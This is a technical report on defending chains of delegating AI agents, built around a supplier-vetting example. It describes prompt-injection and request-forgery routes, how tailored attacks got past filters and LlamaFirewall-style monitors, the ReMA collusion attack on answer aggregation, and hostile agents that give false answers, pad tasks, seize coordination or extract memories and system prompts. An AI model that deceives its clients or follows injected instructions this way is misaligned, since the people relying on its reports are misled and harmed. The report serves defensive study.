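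One of the two content-fetching tools on JPMorgan's server checked a list of approved domains, but the other fetched anything. The bank had copied the component from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so the flaw did not come from the copied code. This supports Mohiuddin's argument in May that the problem is structural and that teams with no shared code or owner will keep producing it. But we can't tell from five fixes how common the flaw is without knowing how many servers Mohiuddin examined.

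They also don't show that attackers can move from tool servers into chains of remote agents. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an internet draft, describes that possibility under the name Protocol Pivoting. In this pattern, an injected instruction makes an agent call an internal tool through MCP. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits its trust and negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name. The draft offers the pattern for further analysis and reports no such attack.

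This is probably not a new class of attack. Request forgery is decades old in web security, and the attacker gets in through ordinary prompt injection. The idea is useful in practice because a company that tests its MCP servers and its A2A agents separately can approve both and still miss an attack route that runs through them. A tool server can stop forged requests, even from a hijacked agent, by checking every address at the moment it connects, but no comparable fix exists for prompt injection.

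### When the attacker bypasses the model

A trusted remote agent can also start sending hostile replies without any prompt injection. In July 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw called Rogue Agent in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. Developers could add their own Python code to an agent. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), this code ran in an environment shared by every agent in the same project. The environment had excessive privileges, and code running there could overwrite its files. Malicious code in one agent could therefore take control of the others, read their conversations and steal credentials.

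The attacker could also choose messages for the bots to send, such as requests to re-enter a password. According to The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026), the attacker needed permission to edit at least one agent in the project, and the flaw affected only agents that used the custom code feature. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, Google finished fixing it in June 2026, and Varonis knew of no attacks before the fix.

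If the vetting company had built its agent on a platform with this flaw, an insider who could edit one unrelated chatbot might have written the vetting agent's replies. The agent card, its signature and the encrypted connection would all have been genuine. The client could not have prevented this, because the missing isolation would have been inside the vetting company's systems. The client's only defense would have been to treat every reply as if a stranger had written it.

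### Treating replies as untrusted data

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the model to treat replies as data and not obey them. Qiao and colleagues tested four versions of this instruction with an agent that summarised a web page containing a hidden command. The command was meant either to change the agent's behaviour or to give it a new role. Each figure is the attack success rate over 50 trials.

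| Instructions to the agent | Changed behaviour | Changed role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| A list of things not to do | 100% | 94% |
| The same list, plus a prescribed way to respond | 4% | 0% |
| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |

Telling the agent exactly what to do next worked well, while warnings helped little and prohibitions alone did not help at all. But zero successful attacks in 50 trials is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The attacks also used fixed wording, whereas a real attacker would rewrite the command until it got past the new instructions.

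Filters have a similar weakness. In another of their tests, a classifier recognised a blunt injection attempt but labelled a more reasonable-sounding request as safe, and the agent then opened a forbidden file in 80% of trials. A filter on the agent's output blocked a four-digit secret code, but when the researchers asked for commas between the digits, the code got through every time.

Stronger research models and filters have not held up much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including prompts, filters and specially trained models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that a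 simple filter that cleans tool output did almost perfectly on four public benchmarks. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too weak.

A low attack success rate on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a client can safely read a hostile agent's reply. These measures take little effort, so the manufacturer might as well use them, but it should plan for the model following instructions in the reply anyway.

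### Fixing the plan before the reply arrives

A client can instead decide what to do before it reads anything from the remote agent. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "get the report, extract the debt and the rating, put them in the purchase file".
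2. A reading model extracts those values from the reply. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can corrupt a value but cannot make the model do anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules. It could, for example, refuse to put a rival's bid in a message to the vetting agent.

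The planning model never reads the reply, so nothing in the reply can add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. This trade-off seems reasonable for a purchase of industrial pumps, though perhaps not for a minor errand.

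The larger drawback is that a plan written in advance is inflexible, which causes trouble when the next step depends on what the reply contains. If the vetting agent finds that the supplier changed its name last year, a good buyer would look up the old name too, but the program contains no such step. The planner can include branches for foreseeable cases, and it can stop and ask the user about the rest. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where.

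CaMeL does not ensure that the text itself is accurate. If the hidden white text makes the reading model extract "low risk" from a damning report, the program will put "low risk" in the purchase file.

### Restricting which agents may act next

A less rigid approach lets the agent choose its steps as it goes but blocks the ones that don't fit the task. Palo Alto Networks recommends a version called context grounding. The client records the purpose of the user's request, checks every message from the remote agent against it, and ends the session if the conversation drifts from that purpose. This would probably have caught an order for shares during a request for news. It might not catch a vetting agent that asks about rival bids, since prices are a plausible subject in a conversation about buying pumps.

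*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past LlamaFirewall, a defence from Meta, and similar checks that ask a model whether each step is likely to further the user's goal. The attacks worked even when an advanced model made the judgement. An attacker only has to present the harmful step as necessary, for instance as the way to fix an error, because the checking model doesn't see enough of the situation to tell that it isn't.

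The replacement, ControlValve, uses a map, set in advance, of which agents may call which others and in what order. It adds rules for each call and blocks any sequence that is not on the map. For the supplier check, the map could let the purchasing agent go from the vetting report to a draft recommendation, and from there to a person. It would contain no route from the report to the payment agent, however persuasive the report was. In Google's repository, a map without a route from the public agent to the privileged one would have blocked the attack.

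The map is only as good as the model that draws it, and it blocks useful detours as well as harmful ones. It also applies only within the company, so the manufacturer can control which of its own agents act on the report, but not whether the vetting agent hires the records agent.

Nandy measured several restrictions together. Giving each agent only the tools its role needs eliminated privilege escalation, and cleaning text at the boundaries between agents cut indirect injection by 78%. Signing messages and recording their origin cut injection between agents by 91%, though signatures help less against a hostile remote agent, which can sign its own malicious reply. Combined with monitoring for unusual messages, these measures reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. An attacker who can keep trying would still get through eventually.

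According to Google Cloud, traditional controls don't account for what an agent is trying to do and can restrict it too much, while a model's own judgement is vulnerable to prompt injection. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform now uses a design between the two, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. The platform checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the call runs. Such rules are easier to write than a map of permitted calls, but they leave more to interpretation, so attacks like those on LlamaFirewall may also work here.

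### Firewalls and structured replies

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that represent different parties, using travel planning as its example. It places two firewalls between a user's agent and the outside agents. One translates incoming messages into a small, closed language that the developer controls, so the user's agent never reads the original wording. The other reduces outgoing personal data to the level of detail the task needs. The system derives its rules from earlier conversations, and the outside agent cannot influence those rules during the current one.

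A closed language limits how much information a remote agent can send back. Suppose the manufacturer accepts only a risk rating with three levels, ten yes-or-no answers and a debt below ten million euros, given in whole thousands. This allows 3 × 2¹⁰ × 10,000 possible reports, or about 31 million. Choosing among them takes about 25 bits, roughly as much as three characters of ordinary text, and no one can write a useful instruction in three characters. A field for "other comments" would remove this protection, and even a field for directors' names needs a length limit and a check for unusual contents.

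The closed language can't express findings that its developers didn't anticipate. If the vetting agent discovers that the supplier's owner also controls one of the rival bidders, the manufacturer would want to know, but the form has no field for it. Developers can add one after they have seen such a case, but the first such finding is lost. The outgoing firewall would have stopped most of the leak in the first smuggling demonstration, because no news briefing requires the client's system instructions, but it also makes some honest questions harder to answer.

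### Confirmation by a person

Palo Alto Networks considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence against session smuggling. The software, not the model, should pause the task and ask for approval through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the screen. In the second demonstration, this prompt would have shown the user an order for ten shares. It would not have helped in the first, where the client answered questions and took no action that looked sensitive. The company therefore also recommends showing users what their agent is doing, including its tool calls and any instructions from the remote agent.

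Human approval takes time and can cause consent fatigue. It also guards against bad decisions less well than against bad actions. If a remote agent wrongly reports "supplier checked, no debts", the buyer who reads this has no reason to refuse the order, so the mistake goes through with the buyer's approval.

### One supplier report

Suppose a hostile vetting agent replies with a low risk rating, a ten-page report containing hidden instructions, a link to a "register extract" and a question about the prices of rival bids. With these defences in place, the manufacturer's software would handle the reply as follows.

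1. Before sending the task, the purchasing agent writes its plan: request the report, extract 12 fields, draft a recommendation and ask a buyer to approve it. The software will run no other steps.
2. When the question about prices arrives, the outgoing firewall finds that bids are not on the list of things the vetting agent may receive. It answers with a fixed refusal. A question about which of two similarly named companies to check would pass, because the registration number is on the list.
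3. The software doesn't follow the link. If a buyer needs the extract, a separate machine with no access to the internal network downloads it.
4. A model without tools reads the ten pages and fills in the fields. The hidden instructions may corrupt this model's answers, but the software discards anything that isn't a valid value.
5. The purchasing agent drafts its recommendation from the fields alone. One of them is a yes-or-no entry for "findings that do not fit this form", and a "yes" sends the full report to a buyer.
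6. The buyer sees the proposed order, the source of each value and the original report on a screen that the purchasing agent cannot change.

The vetting agent has no access to bids or internal servers and cannot trigger payments. In exchange, the manufacturer pays for extra model calls, has to wait for a buyer and loses most of the benefit of letting two agents talk freely. The yes-or-no entry recovers some of that benefit, but an attacker who influences the reading model could keep the entry at "no". For a large order, the buyer should therefore read the report even if the entry is "no".

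If the vetting agent invents its findings, the rating "low" and the entry "no unpaid debts" will still pass every check on this list, because they are valid values in the right fields.

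## Checking work that cannot be reproduced exactly

To catch an invented finding, the manufacturer has to compare the report with something the vetting agent does not control. Ordering the same report again does not expose the invention, because honest answers also vary and matching answers prove little. Suppose an honest agent repeats a "low risk" rating 80% of the time, while a bribed agent saves its false rating and repeats it every time. Two matching ratings are then slightly more likely to come from the bribed agent. An honest agent may also make the same mistake twice if it reads the same doctored website both times.

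Checking the result itself can show that an agent's report is true. Asking several agents shows only whether they agree, and verifying the computation shows only which program ran.

### Checking the result

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A client can run its own tests on a program that a remote agent wrote. A proof checker, a small program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can confirm a theorem even if its author is unreliable, although the client still has to read the statement to see that it is the right theorem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls this property verifiability. Verifiable tasks require little trust in the agent, while open-ended research requires a trusted agent or extensive oversight.

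Vetting a supplier is closer to open-ended research, but the manufacturer can split the task into parts that are easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", in which a client keeps dividing a task until it can verify each part. For example, if the manufacturer asks for every lawsuit since 2020 with its court and case number, a buyer can look up each entry. The manufacturer can then judge for itself whether three lawsuits are too many.

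A test should also check whether the agent did anything it wasn't asked to do. AppWorld, a benchmark described in *DelegateEval* (2026), inspects the applications after an agent finishes to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything else. This inspection can still miss a backdoor, a weakness the agent hides in working code for later use.

For a long report, the buyer can check a random sample of the sources. Suppose the report contains 40 findings, the agent invented four of them, and the buyer looks up ten. The chance of missing all four is

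(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30,

so the buyer catches the agent 70% of the time. If only one finding is false, the chance drops to 25%. The agent has to commit to the whole report before it knows which findings the buyer will choose, so it can't save its honest work for the sample. Sampling doesn't reveal omissions, however. A report that leaves out a debt has no source to look up, and the buyer would have to order the register extract separately.

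The manufacturer can also keep testing the agent after approval by mixing questions with known answers into its real orders. If an agent skips the work on a random 10% of its tasks and gets those wrong, 29 planted questions will expose it about 95% of the time. This method works well against an agent that skips work, but not against one bribed to lie about a single supplier.

A language model could do much of this checking, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a hostile agent may include instructions to the checking model in the work it submits. The checking model therefore needs the same protections as any other model that reads a reply from an unknown source.

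### Asking several agents

When checking a result would cost too much, the manufacturer can put the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents answer the question "Does this supplier have unpaid debts?", and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three agents are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

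A majority vote among five honest agents lowers the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If one agent always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the other four are, which happens 1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 18.1% of the time. The manufacturer has then paid for five agents but gets a result barely better than one honest agent would give. If two agents always vote wrong, a mistake by any of the three honest agents makes the majority wrong, and the error rate rises to 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

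Honest agents can also make the same mistakes. If all five share a flaw that makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions, and independent mistakes raise each agent's total error rate to 20%, the majority is wrong 11.0% of the time. Adding more agents with the same flaw cannot bring that below 10%.

This example implies a correlation of 0.44 between any two agents' errors, which is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine language models that judged the same items. The number of independent votes that n correlated judges are worth is roughly

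n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For the nine judges, this comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would have been expected to do this on less than one item in the whole set. Five agents with the same correlation would be worth just under two votes.

Even this may be too optimistic for open-ended questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that estimates from pairwise correlations understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all the models failed together. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, but a client still has to work out which one.

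*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how hard it is to pick out the correct answer when models disagree. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of that gap probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

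Models from different vendors can make the same mistakes, so buying from several vendors helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors shared by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

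Agents that share a data source also aren't independent, even if each runs a different model. Five agents that read the supplier's website all see the same white text, and five that search one outdated register all miss the same debt. The manufacturer would learn more by sending one agent to the debt register and another to the court records.

### A voting rule for written answers

Agents usually return paragraphs, which a client can't count like votes. It needs an aggregation rule, a method for turning several replies into one. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested five existing rules:

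- a model summarises all the replies
- a detector first removes replies that look like prompt injection, and a model summarises the rest
- the client picks the reply whose agent reports the most confidence
- the client picks the reply to which a separately trained model gives the most confidence
- several models score the replies, and the client picks the one with the best combined score.

The researchers built a system in which a manager agent divides a task and gives each part to a group of ten agents. In one group, two of the ten were hostile and could collude. Their attack, ReMA, first tests false replies on a copy of the manager. One model drafts the false replies, the copy combines them with honest ones, and another model scores the result and suggests improvements, for up to 15 rounds.

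Across 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, every existing rule was vulnerable. The attack success rate reached 100% in the worst case, when the attacker knew the honest replies, the rule and the manager's model. An attacker who knew none of these still made the summarising rule give a wrong answer on 61% of news tasks, and a specific false answer on 49%.

The paper's own rule, SecMAS, converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It measures the similarity of two replies by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With m agents, of which at most f are hostile, it adds up each reply's similarity to its m − f − 2 closest neighbours and picks the reply with the highest total. With ten agents and f = 2, each total covers six neighbours, so two colluding agents can't get a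 high total just by agreeing with each other.

Attacks on SecMAS, including versions designed against it, succeeded 0 to 2% of the time. Without an attack, its answers were about as good as those of the other rules. It still worked well when three out of ten agents were hostile, but it became vulnerable when the researchers set f to 1 and two agents were hostile. With only one agent in the group, the attack always succeeded.

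The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If every honest reply has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer, the reply that SecMAS picks has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If honest replies have a similarity of 0.95, the bound therefore guarantees a similarity of only 0.49 for the chosen reply. In the experiments, the final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones. If individual replies were no closer than that, the bound would fall below −1, the lowest value a cosine can take, and guarantee nothing. A second theorem limits how close the chosen reply can be to the attacker's preferred answer, under the same assumption about honest replies.

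Similarity in meaning is also a poor test for small lies, because "The supplier has no unpaid debts" and "The supplier has unpaid debts" may have very similar embeddings. ReMA rewarded answers that strayed far from the truth, so the experiments provide little evidence about an attacker who changes a single word. The manufacturer can reduce this problem by asking for fixed fields and holding a separate vote on each one.

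SecMAS also doesn't help when honest agents make the same mistake, because it favours the answer most agents give. The experiments could easily miss such mistakes, because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the reference answers, judged the results and was one of the six models behind the agents. However, Claude Opus 5 checked the reference answers to the main tasks. Asking ten agents also costs about ten times as much as asking one, and up to ten companies learn that the manufacturer is buying pumps.

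### Verifying the computation

A client may also want to know whether the vetting company ran the model it promised. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. A provider can save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer digits), but the cause can also be an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks.

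#### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that the machine's operator can't read or change it. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The client compares this hash with one it already trusts. This lets the client pin the software, which is normally impossible with a remote agent. The vetting company could keep its code secret if an auditor inspected the code in confidence and published only the hash.

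Current systems also cover graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup where the client checks one signed report for the main processor and another for the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this protection adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a full check of both processors and the application took about 1.18 seconds. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), runs whole agents this way and matches the performance of unprotected ones.

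The client has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that extract secrets through a device attached to a computer's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. But a vetting company that owns the machine has the physical access needed to defeat the hardware that is supposed to restrain it. The client should also be selective about which chips it accepts, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract a root secret behind the attestations of one AMD processor generation.

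*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that even a sound attestation proves only which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. An attested vetting agent can still obey the instructions hidden in white text on the supplier's website.

#### Cryptographic proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the model, and attaches a mathematical proof that these weights produced this output from this input. The proof doesn't depend on a trusted chip and can keep the weights secret. Anyone can check it in milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), but producing it is slow.

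*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested a system called zkLLM, which took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals mainly with proofs of training, took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove the parts of a 512-token pass that it covers, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer so that many machines can prove different layers at once.

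Karvonen and colleagues cite an older estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, and one proof over the finished text should take far less time. But the models involved are small by current standards, and a vetting agent may call its model dozens of times per report. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of cryptographic proofs at roughly 100 to 10,000 times the original computation.

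*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a lighter protocol. The provider commits to all intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Verification takes 12.44 milliseconds, though the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. A provider that cheats elsewhere in the network could presumably go undetected in a single check, so the protocol seems better suited to repeated audits than to one important report.

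#### Statistical checks

Karvonen and colleagues accept that honest runs differ and measure by how much. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, which fixes the random part of every token choice. The verifier then feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. For each token, it calculates

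gap = highest score under this seed − score of the provider's token.

The gap is zero when the provider and the verifier choose the same token, which happens more than 98% of the time if the provider is honest. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a cheaper model causes more and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold it set using honest runs.

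In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR distinguished runs with 4-bit quantization from honest ones within 300 tokens in the best case, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) when false alarms were limited to 1%. Milder compression of the model's stored working data typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model when honest providers used different GPUs.

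A variant called Activation-DiFR used compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values to detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens. But the fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any report, run the correct model over it and obtain valid fingerprints.

Both methods need the model's weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. They also need the full prompt, which opaque execution allows the vetting company to withhold. An auditor bound to secrecy might get access, but the manufacturer probably wouldn't. *One Token Is Enough* avoids both requirements by identifying a model from its one-token answers to trivial prompts. An agent's own instructions and tools would probably change those answers, so the method works better on a bare model than on an agent.

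### The right model with the wrong inputs

Suppose the vetting company proves that it ran the promised model. It could still have given the model a forged register extract that shows no debts, in which case the report would be false even though the proof was valid.

Grigor and colleagues therefore verify the agent's tool calls as well as its model. A published identity document lists the agent's model and tools and a way to verify each one. The client accepts an answer only if every proof is valid and the steps fit together.

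Notarised connections can be used to check an agent's calls to web tools. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and the tool, for example a debt register, so that the agent's operator can't complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents. The operator can't alter the register's extract without invalidating the signature, and the register doesn't have to change its software. The overhead is typically less than three times that of a direct call. *TessPay* (2026) would hold back an agent's payment until notarised proofs of the delegation, the model call and the tool call pass verification.

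This method assumes that the register is honest. It also doesn't stop the operator from running the agent repeatedly and sending only the answer the operator prefers. Suppose an honest agent wrongly rates a bad supplier "low risk" 20% of the time. In ten runs, the operator has an 89% chance of getting at least one such rating, with a genuine proof attached. If the client chose the random seed, the operator would have less freedom to do this, but could still vary when and in what order the agent searches.

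| What the manufacturer wants to know | What can establish it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the promised model process this input? | Cryptographic proof, attested hardware or a statistical check | The input may be forged |
| Did the approved agent code run? | Attested hardware | The code may follow injected instructions |
| Did the register return this extract? | A notarised connection | The register may be out of date |
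| Did the operator send every answer? | None of these by itself | The operator may have picked a favourable run |
| Does the supplier have unpaid debts? | An extract that the manufacturer orders itself | A debt may not be registered yet |

### Choosing a check

A check is worth its cost, c, if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, and L is the loss that the manufacturer avoids by catching it before it acts. If the manufacturer can undo the action, L is only the cost of undoing it, plus any damage done before someone notices.

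Suppose a report is wrong 2% of the time and a check catches 70% of errors. The check is worth up to 2,800 euros before an irreversible prepayment of 200,000 euros, but only 28 euros if the manufacturer could cancel the order for 2,000 euros. Spending two hours of a buyer's time on the check makes sense only in the first case, while a 15-euro register extract with the same detection rate makes sense in both.

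The manufacturer shouldn't apply the formula too precisely. In the cost model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in ability can change whether it is best not to delegate, to delegate with checks or to delegate without them. An attacker can also change p. If a dishonest supplier learns that nobody checks orders below 10,000 euros, it will keep its orders below that amount, so the manufacturer should also check some small orders at random.

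For most delegations, the following rule should be enough:

1. Always run the cheap checks on the result, such as tests and lookups.
2. If the action is reversible, go ahead and check a random sample afterwards, while there is still time to dispute the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agent deposit a bond that it loses if a challenge succeeds. The dispute period has to be long enough for errors to surface, which may take months with a failing supplier.
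3. If the action is irreversible and the stakes are high, check first, using at least one source that none of the agents control, and have a person approve it.
4. Pay for several agents only if they use different models and sources, and if the task reveals nothing that the manufacturer needs to keep secret.
5. Ask for attested hardware or another proof of computation when it matters who can read the data or which model runs, and add notarised tool calls when the operator might forge the evidence.
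6. If no affordable check is good enough, make the action smaller or reversible, for example by ordering one pump first or paying on delivery. If that isn't possible, don't delegate the decision.

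## Tracing a chain of agents and assigning blame

A false report will sometimes get past every check. Suppose the manufacturer prepays the pump supplier, which goes bankrupt a month later. The supplier's debts were in the register all along. The manufacturer has to find out whether the records agent missed the debts, the vetting agent left them out, or the purchasing agent misread the report.

No company can answer this from its own records, which cover only its own exchanges. The vetting company sees the most, but it may be at fault itself and it chooses which records to share. Because A2A loses the manufacturer's identity between hops, even matching the three companies' records can take guesswork. Nobody can set up monitoring of the whole route in advance, because the route doesn't exist until each agent has chosen the next one.

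### What one hostile agent can do

Laws and colleagues measured the damage on AgentNet, an existing system in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. The tasks came from HiddenBench, which divides the facts needed for each answer among the agents so that none can solve the task alone. A team of four agents trained on 20 tasks, then attempted 20 new ones five times each. In every run, the researchers picked one agent at random to be hostile. They used two models, gpt-6.1-sol and the smaller, open-weight Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, which solved 91% and 38% of the tasks, respectively, without an attacker.

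They tried 13 attacks. Five of them aimed to make the final answer wrong:

| Attack on correctness | Success with gpt-6.1-sol | Success with Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the user a false answer | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite the task for later agents | 100% | 100% |
| Tell an honest agent to give the false answer | 86% | 91% |
| Pass on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Tamper with the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |

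These rates count only runs that the clean system solved and in which the task reached the hostile agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached that agent in 69% to 74% of the solvable runs, so the first attack spoiled about 71% of all solvable runs and the false intermediate result spoiled about a third. These lower figures are more realistic for a client that sends tasks to a pool of agents. The manufacturer chooses its vetting agent directly, so a hostile vetting agent would receive every task, and the rates in the table apply. The Qwen rates are based on only about 20 runs each.

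The four attacks on cost mostly leave the answer unchanged, so the client may notice only the higher bill. In the most expensive one, the attacker padded the task by repeating it, and every later agent had to read the padding. This raised gpt-6.1-sol's input from about 24,000 tokens per task to 188,000, or 7.7 times as many, while the running time rose by only 30%. The attacker chooses how much padding to add, so the increase could be larger. Qwen could read only 32,768 tokens at once, so the attack on it used less padding, and its input rose to 1.5 times the normal amount.

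In another attack, the hostile agent declared itself the coordinator and ordered the others to send all work back to it. This raised the number of hops from about 3 to about 36 with gpt-6.1-sol and made tasks take 3.2 times as long with Qwen, the largest delay in the study. Always choosing the least capable agent raised the number of hops to about 20 with gpt-6.1-sol. The cost attacks also lowered gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 91% to between 74% and 84%.

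The remaining four attacks were designed to steal information. When the hostile agent asked another agent to repeat its memories of earlier tasks, the stolen text was a 94% match for the memories that the victim had retrieved for the current task if the agents ran gpt-6.1-sol, and a 55% match if they ran Qwen. Qwen's figure was lower mainly because it refused more often. Neither figure measures how much of the victim's whole memory leaked. With gpt-6.1-sol, the system still solved 83% of the tasks during this attack. A client of a vetting agent could therefore receive a useful report while another agent collected the vetting agent's notes on that client's competitors.

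The same request for an agent's system prompt got 1% from gpt-6.1-sol but 33% from Qwen. Laws and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained its model to refuse such requests. Similar training might protect memories too, though an agent has to share some of what it remembers to be useful.

### A signed record of every hop

To make these attacks traceable, Laws and colleagues have every agent sign what it passes on. Each message contains the task's identifier, the time, the step number, the deadline, the sender, the receiver, the work done in this step, the work remaining, the list of agents allowed to take part, and a hash of the previous message. The sender signs a hash of these contents with its private key, adds the message to the earlier ones and forwards the whole trace. Each company needs its own key. In the reimbursement experiment by Donno and colleagues, a shared key let the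 hospital's agent rewrite the record.

For the failed supplier check, the trace might look like this:

| Step | Sender and receiver | Work completed | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer to purchasing agent | None | Check the supplier and recommend |
| 1 | Purchasing agent to vetting agent | None | Report on ownership and debts |
| 2 | Vetting agent to records agent | Review of the supplier's website | Search the debt register |
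| 3 | Records agent to vetting agent | Two unpaid debts found | Write the report |
| 4 | Vetting agent to purchasing agent | "Low risk, no debts" | Write a recommendation |
| 5 | Purchasing agent to buyer | "Safe to buy" | None |

At every step, the receiver checks that the signature is valid and that the sender and receiver are correct and on the allowed list. It compares the task identifier, deadline and allowed list with those the buyer signed in step 0. It also checks that the deadline hasn't passed, that the time and step number make sense, and that it hasn't accepted this step before. The receiver can verify only the latest signature, but Laws and colleagues recommend verifying the whole trace because the added overhead is negligible compared with that of the model calls.

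Here the vetting agent has left two debts out of its report. If it leaves step 3 unchanged, the trace shows the records agent's finding directly above the false report. If it changes step 3 to "no debts", the records agent's signature no longer matches, and the purchasing agent rejects the message.

A cleverer vetting agent could remove steps 2 and 3 and sign a new step 2 addressed to the purchasing agent. That trace would pass all the receiver's checks. But the records agent still holds the original step 2 with the vetting agent's signature. Because an honest agent signs only one message per step, an auditor who collects the records of every agent on the allowed list could prove that the vetting agent cheated. The auditor could prove cheating in the same way if the vetting agent asked two records agents and reported only the more convenient answer.

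The trace doesn't show what an agent does outside the protocol, such as selling the questionnaire or consulting an unlisted agent. If the records agent lies in step 3, its signature proves only that it made the claim. If the two agents collude, they can sign any history.

The allowed list forces the vetting company to name its subcontractors in advance. The manufacturer would welcome this, but the list also prevents the vetting agent from bringing in an unlisted specialist halfway through the task.

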